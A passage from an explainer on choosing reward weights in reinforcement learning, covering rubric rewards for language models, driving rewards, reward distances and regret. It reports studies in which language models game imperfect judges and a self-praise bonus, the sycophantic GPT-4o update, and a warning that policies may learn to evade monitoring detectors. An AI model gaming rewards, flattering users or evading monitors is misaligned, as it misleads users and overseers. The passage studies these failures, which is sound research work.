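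None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. The all-or-nothing rule may not matter, since a version of the rewritten groups with partial credit reached 36.3, and the judge's single overall score did as well as the best groups. The researchers therefore don't claim that strict grouping is superior.

No model trained with these rewards came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. Credit for separate groups still adds up, so a model can still gain by writing more, and the best grouped version's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset produced a model with an appropriateness of 66.3, higher than with any rubric reward tested, and about the same HealthBench score as the best grouped version. But the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a separate test of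 medical exam questions, while the grouped version lost almost nothing.

The results also vary by subject. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing, though the medical figure comes from a slightly different set of prompts. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. A change that works for medical advice therefore may not work elsewhere.

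A group should contain only essential criteria. Otherwise, grouping can leave the original problem in place. Suppose the essential criterion from the earlier example is grouped with one optional criterion, and the other three optional criteria form a second group. An answer that meets all four optional criteria but misses the essential one still earns the second group's 0.9 out of 2.2, or 0.41. An answer that meets only the essential criterion now earns nothing.

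*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but adds strict criteria for the few requirements that high scores elsewhere should not offset. The paper trains agents that use software tools and scores each run on four dimensions: the safety of its tool choices, the inputs it gives the tools, its final response and its helpfulness. A run that violates a strict criterion gets a penalty score for that whole dimension. On Qwen3-8B, this method cut the average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while a simpler rule-based reward cut it to 24.2%. The method also lowered performance on a test of tool use from 83.7% to 79.5%. These results are for the complete reward, so they don't show how much the strict criteria contributed.

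This reward can also favor runs that don't finish. The rubric score runs from −1 to 1, and a run that hits the length limit before finishing gets −0.5. A finished run that meets less than a quarter of the weighted criteria scores below −0.5, so it would have earned a higher reward by hitting the limit. Fixed penalties outside the rubric are weights too, and a designer needs to compare them with the scores the rubric can produce.

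### Fooling the judge and exploiting the rubric

A model can earn undeserved credit when the judge makes mistakes, or earn credit fairly under a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the results.

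Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria the model had just started to earn credit for. With the weaker judge, the weighted share of this new credit that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise steadily. The judge often gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but never made the required claim. These are measurement errors, like the delivery robot's blind sensor, and changing the weights doesn't correct them.

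On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. That judge's scores kept rising, so they didn't show the decline. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Training with a stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. The three checking models compared the resulting medical model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

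Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require claims to be true or something unwanted to be absent. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

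A rough calculation suggests that moving weight to the absence criteria would not be enough. Presence scores rose by 14.9 points and absence scores fell by only 2.0, so the absence criteria would need about 88% of the weight before the trained model scored lower than the original. This calculation ignores that a model trained under different weights would also have behaved differently. Rewriting the absence criteria to cover more kinds of error is probably more useful than increasing their weight, because the existing ones captured little of the decline that the checking models detected.

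*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes that missing criteria cause the problem, because its researchers improved appropriateness without changing any criteria. But regrouping the same criteria recovered a third of the loss, so something else must account for the rest, and that could be missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they trained each combination of subject and judge only once.

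#### A bonus that should have had no weight

An unwanted feature is easier to study when its weight is known. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of α to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and the model's praise of its own answer. None of these makes an answer better, so the correct value of α is zero.

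They trained Qwen3-4B with α set to 0.5 on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. On HealthBench, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, while the one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8.

The exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It usually began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones early in training, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting it on both datasets. The model never learned to exploit the bonus for blessing phrases on the instruction-following dataset, perhaps because such phrases were too rare there for it to discover the reward. A wrong weight can therefore cause no visible harm for hundreds of steps, or for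 a whole training run.

Wang and colleagues also tried α at 0.3 and 1.0. A larger bonus made exploitation begin sooner but hardly affected how fast it spread afterwards. When the bonus rewarded a format, the share of answers using it took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at all three values of α. They attribute this to the difficulty of producing the format, which the untrained model did only 66% of the time when asked directly.

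### Weights chosen by a language model

Each prompt often has its own rubric, so people can't set all the weights by hand. A language model can assign weights directly, but Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, doubted that it could judge a whole rubric at once. They instead asked GPT-4.1 which of two criteria matters more for a given prompt. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the answers agreed.

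The method turns each preference into a fixed ratio α (not the bonus that Wang and colleagues used). If criterion i matters more than criterion j, the entry a_ij in a table of comparisons is α and the reverse entry is 1/α. If neither matters more, both are 1. The weights are the solution to

$$A w=\lambda_{\max}w,$$

where A is the table and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. When the comparisons are perfectly consistent, this gives weights whose ratios match every entry in the table. When they are too inconsistent, for example because the model prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, it compares every pair again with its earlier reasons in view. The new comparisons replace the old ones only if they are more consistent.

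Yang and colleagues use the capital of France as an example. Suppose the criteria are a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores 0.67, and a plain "Paris" scores 0.33. If correctness beats both other criteria and α is 3, the weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so "Paris" scores 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.4. At an α of 2 the two answers tie. Even at an α of 3, a wrong answer that met four minor criteria would outscore a plain "Paris", so better weights make it harder for minor criteria to make up for a wrong answer but don't prevent it.

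Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of paired answers, where people or benchmark designers had identified the better answer in each pair. They changed the weights but kept the criteria and verdicts the same. The table shows how often the weighted total favoured the better answer.

| Test set | Equal weights | Importance labels | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
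| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| Chat-Hard | 80.5% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| Precise-IF | 72.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |

The middle column uses the labelling method of Gunjal and colleagues. Pairwise comparisons always did best, but labels gave much of the same gain with far fewer questions. A rubric with 30 criteria needs 870 comparisons before any revision, if each pair is compared in both orders. Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold for revision separately for each test set. This may have favoured their method slightly, although any α of 2 or more gave similar accuracy.

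The weights made more difference in training. Yang and colleagues trained three models on prompts from real conversations and measured how often a judge preferred their answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length. Training with equal weights raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score from 16.7% to 19.1%, while training with pairwise weights raised it to 23.5%. With equal and pairwise weights, respectively, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.8% and 37.7%, and Qwen3-4B scored 43.7% and 46.4%. The table gives one score for each method, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

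### Do the exact weights matter?

Effects were much smaller in other experiments. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. This rise is about what we might expect from chance, since another of their runs with apparently the same setup as the 37.2% one scored 35.9%, so it probably doesn't mean that labels are harmful. The content of the criteria mattered more. Training with rubrics written with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without one.

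Two 2026 studies found more extreme results. In one, putting 60% of the weight on syntax lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. In the other, changing the reward values barely affected accuracy.

The drop in syntax suggests imperfect training, just as an increase in near-misses would if the robot's designer had raised c. This assumes that the other weights kept their proportions and that the syntax score measured what was rewarded. The result would then show that training is sensitive to the weights, not that the best policy is. In the other study, accuracy may have stayed stable because rewards that rank the answers in the same order favour the same best answer. Changing the sizes of those rewards may affect only how training gets there.

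The results of these experiments differ because the experiments changed different things. Yang and colleagues used rubrics with trivial and overlapping criteria, where equal weights give the trivial criteria too much influence. In the medical experiments, each criterion was still rewarded separately after the weights changed, so the model could still earn reward by meeting the easy ones. Changing the weights also doesn't affect the reward for an answer that meets every criterion (always 1) or none of them (always 0).

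### Equal weights with unequal effects

A judge can also change the effective weights without anyone intending it. Some systems use the judge's confidence as a continuous score instead of a verdict of 0 or 1. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain, Δ_k, as the difference between the average score of answers that meet it and the average score of answers that don't. The influence of the criterion on the expected reward is its weight multiplied by this gap:

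$$\text{effective weight}=w_k\Delta_k.$$

If the judge separates answers by 30 points on whether they mention a dose and by 10 points on each of two other criteria, the dose criterion outweighs the other two combined, even if the official weights are all equal. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged about 22 points in one dataset, with a standard deviation of about 9.

The rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by rescaling the scores so that every gap was the same, even though they used the true verdicts, which a designer would not normally have. The share of prompts for which the reward ranked every answer correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Rescaling also magnifies noise. If noise typically shifts the judge's scores by 5 points, it amounts to a sixth of a 30-point gap but half of a 10-point gap, so equalising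 the gaps gives the noisier criterion as much influence as the reliable one.

Their own method instead limits extreme scores by finding a typical low score and a typical high score among the current answers and moving anything outside that range to the nearest end. This raised the result from 75.3% to 77.2%. Replacing Mistral-7B with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, while keeping the raw scores gave 84.9%.

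The scoring method made a larger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with two rewards, one using raw scores and the other limited scores, and weighted the criteria equally in both. The model's WritingBench score rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with raw scores and 52.2 with limited scores, averaged over three runs each.

They also found that using the benchmark's official importance weights lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten comparisons and left it unchanged in two. But their correct ranking orders answers by the number of criteria each one meets, which treats all criteria as equally important. Unequal weights would probably produce a different ranking, so this test provides little evidence about whether importance weights are useful.

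### Normalisation can change the weights again

Even if the reward has exactly the intended weights, the training algorithm may change their effect. GRPO usually normalises the rewards within each batch of answers to the same prompt. If r̄ is their average and s their standard deviation, the number used to update the model, called the advantage, is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

The rubric has one essential criterion weighted 1.0 and four optional ones weighted 0.3. On one prompt, half the answers meet the essential criterion, and all the answers are otherwise equal. The rewards differ by 0.45, and after normalisation the advantages are 1 and −1. On another prompt, every answer meets the essential criterion and half also meet one optional criterion. The rewards differ by only 0.14, but the advantages are again 1 and −1. Across these two prompts, the optional criterion therefore influences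 training as strongly as the essential one.

The weights still matter when answers to the same prompt differ on several criteria. If some answers meet the essential criterion and others meet a single optional one, the first group stays ahead after normalisation. But when only one criterion varies, its weight cancels out. This may partly explain why changing α had so little effect on how fast exploitation spread in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. When answers have the same rubric score and differ only in the bonus, their advantages are the same whether α is 0.3 or 1.0.

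A batch of answers provides no training signal if they all get the same reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each rubric into one all-or-nothing group, this happened in about two thirds of the batches, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

*GDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards, identifies another effect of normalising the total. Suppose each answer can earn two rewards, each worth 1. In a batch of two answers, the better one gets the same positive advantage whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though it earned both rewards in the second case. *GDPO* proposes normalising each reward separately before combining them, so that these cases lead to different updates.

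Separate normalisation changes the weights in another way, because it divides each one by the spread of its reward:

$$\text{effective weight in the batch}=\frac{w_k}{s_k}.$$

In a batch of 16 answers, a criterion that 8 answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that a single answer meets has a standard deviation of about 0.24. If each criterion's scores are divided by their standard deviation and the weights are equal, meeting the rare criterion counts about twice as much. This resembles the range effects in importance ratings, except that the spread changes as the model learns. Giving a rare success more credit can be useful, but the designer may not have intended it, and it also gives more credit to a rare mistake by the judge.

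### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

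According to that account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how a model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

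An added signal can do this even if nobody changes the weight on the original one. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. The candid answer gets the higher total reward as long as the weight on user ratings is below one third. Its total is 0.02 higher than the flattering answer's at a weight of 0.3, and 0.04 lower at 0.4. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

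The account is good evidence that OpenAI's staff considered the balance between signals a likely cause. It doesn't establish that the user-feedback signal was responsible on its own, or that a smaller weight would have prevented the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have caused the shift. It published no experiment that removed the new signal or varied its weight while keeping everything else fixed.

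Whether the episode counts as misweighting also depends on what OpenAI wanted from the signal. If it wanted users' approval for its own sake, the signal may have had too much weight. If it wanted to know whether answers helped people, a thumbs-up is an imperfect measure, because people may approve of flattery that does them no good. A lower weight would then reduce the damage without correcting the measurement.

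Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the model because of the positive results.

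## How can a designer test which weights matter?

OpenAI's staff suspected a problem with the balance between their reward signals only after releasing the GPT-4o update. A designer can test weights much earlier. In the easiest test, which needs only arithmetic, the designer calculates the trade-off that the weights imply and asks whether anyone would accept it.

### Trade-offs that nobody would accept

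Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, 10 of them in detail. For nine of those 10, they could estimate the total reward for a car that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway there and one that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked, though presumably everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where road safety standards don't apply.

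In one of these papers, a car travelling at 5 metres per second earned about 5 points every tenth of a second and lost 10 points for a crash, which is what it earned in a fifth of a second. A car that crashed after 12.5 seconds scored 601.5, while a parked car scored −50. Another reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and had a weight of −0.00002 on collision damage, which Knox and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 1. At that weight, 0.02 millimetres of progress makes up for the worst possible damage, which looks like a mismatch of units. Both rewards favour a crash over no trip at all, though they still favour arriving safely, because a crash ends the trip and the car loses what it would have earned afterwards.

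The other two rewards ranked the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes each would tolerate. If G is the total reward for a trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$\frac{\text{successful trips}}{\text{crashes}}=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}.$$

One of the two comes from work by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a crash and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds, so a success scores 0.8 and a crash halfway scores −10.1. A parked car waits out the 20-second limit and scores −1. Compared with staying parked, a success scores 1.8 more and a crash scores 9.1 less, so driving breaks even at about five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the reward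 favours driving over staying parked even if the car crashes about every 0.11 kilometres.

The strictest of the nine rewards allows a crash every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often. To require even their level of safety, a designer would have to raise the crash penalty in the intersection reward from 10 to about 180,000.

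The time limit also affects this trade-off, although it isn't one of the weights. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds for intersections with a blocked view. If the other totals stay the same, the parked car then scores −3, and a policy that crashes once for every two successful crossings scores no worse than staying parked.

The delivery robot's reward has a similar gap. It contains only penalties, so if waiting at the depot carries no penalty, the robot does best by never leaving. The earlier examples assumed that it had to deliver. If it can stay at the depot instead, the designer must add a reward for each delivery. When c (the penalty in minutes for one near-miss) is 50, that reward must exceed 19 minutes for route B to be better than staying.

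One objection is that a realistic crash penalty could teach an unskilled agent not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer can then apply the test to the final weights.

This test shows which trade-offs a reward permits, and these may be much worse than what the trained policy does. A car that can avoid crashes without losing time will avoid them under any crash penalty. The test also covers only the trade-offs someone thinks to check, although the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends the idea to many pairs of trips. Which trade-offs are acceptable can also depend on the setting. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that driving varies with the region, the weather and the type of road. Some trade-offs can be compared with an official figure, such as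 the $11.6 million per statistical life that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020.

### Distances between reward functions

Trade-offs are harder to read from a neural network than from a list of weights. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a way to compare two rewards of any form without training a policy on either.

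The calculation first removes any potential shaping, the kind of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where S and S′ are randomly chosen states and A is a random action. If someone adds a potential Φ to the reward, the extra terms in the average cancel the extra terms in R. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

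$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards ranges from 0 if they are equivalent to 1 if they are opposite. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so the distance stays the same. Shaping doesn't change the distance either.

The robot chooses its route in a single decision, with no shaping to remove. The distance therefore depends only on the correlation between the routes' costs, calculated here with equal coverage of A, B and C.

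| c | EPIC distance from c = 50 | Route taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.65 | A | 6 |
| 21 | 0.63 | B | 0 |
| 40 | 0.24 | B | 0 |
| 150 | 0.41 | C | 4 |

The distance to the true reward hardly changes as c goes from 19 to 21, but the robot switches routes in that range. A c of 150 is closer to the true reward than a c of 21, yet it leads to a worse route.

EPIC can reveal differences between rewards that don't show up in a trained policy's behavior. On the original map, the robot correctly takes B at a c of 40, so a designer watching it would see nothing wrong. But the reward wrongly ranks A above C, so if B closes for repairs, the robot takes A, with a regret of 2.

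Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees low regret. If R is the true reward, the regret from using the policy that is best under R̂ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the two best policies make. If one of those policies makes a transition ten times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution, K must be at least 10. For the robot, K is 3. With ‖R‖₂ taken as the root-mean-square reward, the bound on regret is about 700 minutes when c is 19 and 675 minutes when c is 21. The actual regrets are 6 minutes and 0. The guarantee is useful mainly when the distance is very close to zero. The distance gives no matching lower bound on regret, because in some environments the agent's actions don't affect the outcome, so even opposite rewards cause no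 regret.

Poor coverage can make the distance badly misleading. For the robot with the blind sensor, comparing only routes A, B and C gives a distance of 0, even though the robot's regret is 87 once it finds the playground route, D. The theorem doesn't apply here, because no finite K can make up for a route that the coverage distribution leaves out. With equal coverage of all four routes, the distance is 0.98.

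Broad coverage also has a drawback. Because EPIC draws states independently, it can include transitions that never happen, such as a robot jumping from the depot to the roof. Gleave and colleagues allow this on purpose, since a transition impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward gives inaccurate values on transitions unlike its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons based on only a few of the possible transitions. The choice of formula also matters. *STARC* (2023) scores dozens of variants, including several based on EPIC, and the scores differ considerably.

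The main obstacle for a designer is that computing any distance requires a second reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, arguing that a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be right. That argument is weak when the models share a flaw, as they would if all their data came from a sensor that failed to detect something relevant. For a handwritten reward with a few known options, computing the switching thresholds is more informative than computing a distance.

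### Mapping the best policy across weights

When a designer can write down the environment's probabilities, a computer can find the exact best policy for each set of weights. The results contain no training noise, so any difference between them comes from the weights.

Maass and Kim (2017), in *A Markov decision process approach to optimizing cancer therapy using multiple modalities*, did this for a simple model of cancer treatment. A patient's side effects φ and tumour progression τ each have a level from 0 to 10. In each of three periods, the doctor chooses a strong treatment that is available only once, a milder one that can be repeated, or observation without treatment. The reward depends on the patient's final condition:

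$$c\,(100-\phi^2)+(1-c)\,(100-\tau^2).$$

Maass and Kim computed the best policy for every patient state with the weight on side effects set to 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. As this weight fell, the best policy recommended treatment in more states and used the strong treatment more often when it was still available.

We can work out some of the thresholds from their probabilities. The milder treatment lowers the tumour level by one 60% of the time and raises side effects by one 40% of the time. Observation lowers side effects by one 60% of the time but lets the tumour grow by one level 70% of the time. For a patient in the last period who has already had the strong treatment, and who isn't at either end of either scale, treatment is better than observation when

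$$c\,(2\phi-0.2)<(1-c)\,(2.6\tau+0.1).$$

| Side effects | Tumour | Threshold for c | c = 1/3 | c = 1/2 | c = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.69 | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| 5 | 5 | 0.57 | Treat | Treat | Observe |
| 8 | 5 | 0.45 | Treat | Observe | Observe |

Such a map shows which patients the weight matters for. If a doctor is unsure whether c should be 1/3 or 2/3, the first patient should get treatment with either value, so discussion can focus on the other two.

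The map is only as reliable as the underlying model. Maass and Kim chose the probabilities for illustration instead of estimating them from clinical data, and they found that changing them changed the best policy. When the probability that an untreated tumour grows is 30% instead of 70%, the threshold for the middle patient falls from 0.57 to 0.47, so at equal weights the recommendation changes from treatment to observation. An error in the growth probability can therefore have the same effect as an error in the weight.

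### Retraining with different weights

For most robots and language models, exact calculation is impossible, so the designer has to change the weights, train again and compare the results. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies this way to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Each policy could take 12 to 72 hours to train.

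In Selder and colleagues' main task, the arm must press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. The reward has a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the finger's distance from it and a penalty for effort. They started with weights of 8, 1 and 1 for these terms and changed one weight at a time. They also tested rewards without the effort penalty and compared four formulas for effort.

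Without an effort penalty, every tested bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100% success rate, although larger bonuses slowed learning. The distance weight also hardly affected success. The paper says the distance weights span three orders of magnitude, but the values it lists for this task run from 0.1 to 10, a factor of 100. With an effort penalty, low distance weights caused failures under two of the four formulas. Effort weights above 10 made the arm fail under three of the four, and in some cases it didn't move at all.

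The ratio of the bonus to the distance penalty probably matters little because both favour moving to the right button. Minimising effort conflicts with both, since effort is lowest when the arm stays still. Weights matter most where features favour different behaviours.

#### One weight at a time, or several together

These results also show that changing one weight at a time can mislead a designer. Someone who tested the distance weight only in a reward without an effort penalty would conclude that the weight hardly matters, and might then add an effort penalty that makes it matter a great deal.

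The same thing can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose the designer adds a noise penalty that applies only to route B, starting at 0 with c at 50. Raising only c, to 90, leaves the robot on B, where the total penalty is 23 against 23.8 for C. Raising only the noise penalty, to 3, also leaves it on B, at 22 against 23. Making both changes raises B's total to 26 while C's is 23.8, so the robot switches to C, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

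Testing every combination of weights takes many more training runs than changing one weight at a time. With five values for each of three weights, it takes 125 runs instead of 13. Fixing one weight reduces the 125 to 25, because only the ratios between weights affect the best policy. Training each of those 25 combinations seven times would still take between 2,100 and 12,600 hours at the speeds that Selder and colleagues report. A designer with less time could vary only the weights on conflicting features, or try random combinations.

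#### Why one run per weight is not enough

Two runs with identical weights can produce different policies, because training starts from random network settings and explores at random. The number that fixes these random choices is called the seed. If success rates across seeds have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 28 points, even if changing the weight has no effect. Averaging seven runs at each weight reduces this to about 11 points.

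Selder and colleagues initially used seven seeds per reward for the button task. After finding little variation in most settings, they dropped to three for some rewards and one for others, particularly where performance was low. This saved a lot of computing, but variation can be large in the settings where a weight is close to causing failure. For example, the results varied widely with one effort formula and a distance weight of 0.2. Testing each trained policy on more button presses would not solve this, because it would measure the same policy more precisely without showing what another run would have learned.

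A poor result can also mean that training failed to find the best policy, as in the moon-lander study. With only a bonus as its reward, the arm succeeded less than 25% of the time, even though pressing the right button is the whole task.

A weight that works in one task may not work in another. When the arm had to follow a moving target, it could earn the bonus at every time step instead of once per button. Bonus weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well there, but a weight of 8, which had worked in the button task, made the arm less accurate. A designer who checks only success rates can also miss odd behaviour. By watching videos, the researchers discovered that some arms pressed the red button with the back of the hand.

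### Monitoring the trained policy

After training, a designer can still check whether the policy has started to behave strangely. Pan and colleagues built three automatic detectors for this and tested them on their traffic and pandemic simulations. Each detector needs a trusted policy that people have already judged acceptable. It runs the new policy and, at regular intervals, compares the two policies' probability distributions over actions in the same situation. Two detectors average the distance between these distributions over the run, one using the Jensen–Shannon measure and the other using the Hellinger measure. The third uses the range of the Hellinger distances.

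Pan and colleagues evaluated the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight, merging traffic | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
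| Wrong weight, bottleneck | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Average speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Political cost left out, pandemic | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Averaging the differences between a policy and the trusted one may hide a brief deviation, such as imposing restrictions too early in a pandemic and otherwise acting normally. The range of those differences would reveal it.

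The detectors did better on the two misweighted rewards, scoring 74% to 89%, but each of those tests included only three acceptable policies. In the merging test, an AUROC of 81.0% means the detector correctly ordered 17 of the 21 pairs of one acceptable and one problematic policy. Pan and colleagues also report the best F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. All three detectors reached 0.824 in the merging test, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

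These detectors measure how much a policy differs from a trusted one, not whether the difference is harmful. If the trusted robot takes B, a detector would flag both a new robot that crossed the playground and one that found a faster and safer route. Pan and colleagues also warn that if designers use a detector's score in training, the policy may learn to evade it, so the detector would have to remain reliable even when a policy is trained against it.

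After a policy is flagged, the designer still has to find the cause. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded run, changing it just enough to remove the bad behaviour and comparing the two total rewards. If the bad run scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. For a robot that should have taken B, the designer can make this comparison feature by feature. With c at 19, route A gains 4 points for saving four minutes and loses 3.8 for the extra near-misses, so the weight on near-misses decides which route scores higher. If the robot took D, the reward would favour D at any positive weights, which suggests a fault in the sensor. If it took C with c at 50, the reward would favour B, which suggests a fault in the training.

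## What can be done when the right weights are not known?

The delivery robot's designer may know only that c, the penalty in minutes for one near-miss, is between 20 and 100. That is enough on the original map, because route B is better than A and C throughout that range. Then a new footpath adds route F, which takes 17 minutes and has 0.04 near-misses per trip. F is three minutes slower than B but has 0.06 fewer near-misses per trip, so it is better whenever c is above 50.

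A designer whose best guess is 30 would keep the robot on route B. But that guess could be far off, so it helps to work out how much could be lost by taking each route.

| Route | Cost at c = 20 | Cost at c = 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 40 | 19 |
| B | 16 | 24 | 3 |
| C | 22.4 | 24 | 6.4 |
| F | 17.8 | 21 | 1.8 |

A route's regret is a convex function of c, so it is highest at one end of the range, and only the two ends need to be checked. Route B could be up to 3 minutes worse than the best route, and route F up to 1.8 minutes worse. The minimax regret rule selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is F.

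The rule replaces one guess, the value of c, with two, its lower and upper limits. If the upper limit were 80, B and F would tie, and if it were below 80, the rule would pick B. The rule also doesn't correct for faulty features. Route D, across the playground, still looks best at every c, so its calculated regret is zero.

A more cautious rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst-case reward. Every route's reward falls as c rises, so maximin always picks the route that is best at the highest possible c. If c could range from 20 to 55, maximin would pick F, which is at most 0.3 minutes better than B and could be 1.8 minutes worse. Minimax regret would pick B.

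### Asking only about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to whole policies. With f for a policy's occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state) and R for the set of rewards that are still possible, the rule is

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r\in R}\;\max_{g}\;\big(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\big).$$

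This works like a game in which the designer picks a policy f, and an adversary then picks the reward r that gives f the most regret compared with g, the best policy for r. The policy can randomise, which lowers the worst-case regret further. For example, a robot that takes F on 62.5% of trips and B on the rest has an average regret of at most 1.125 minutes.

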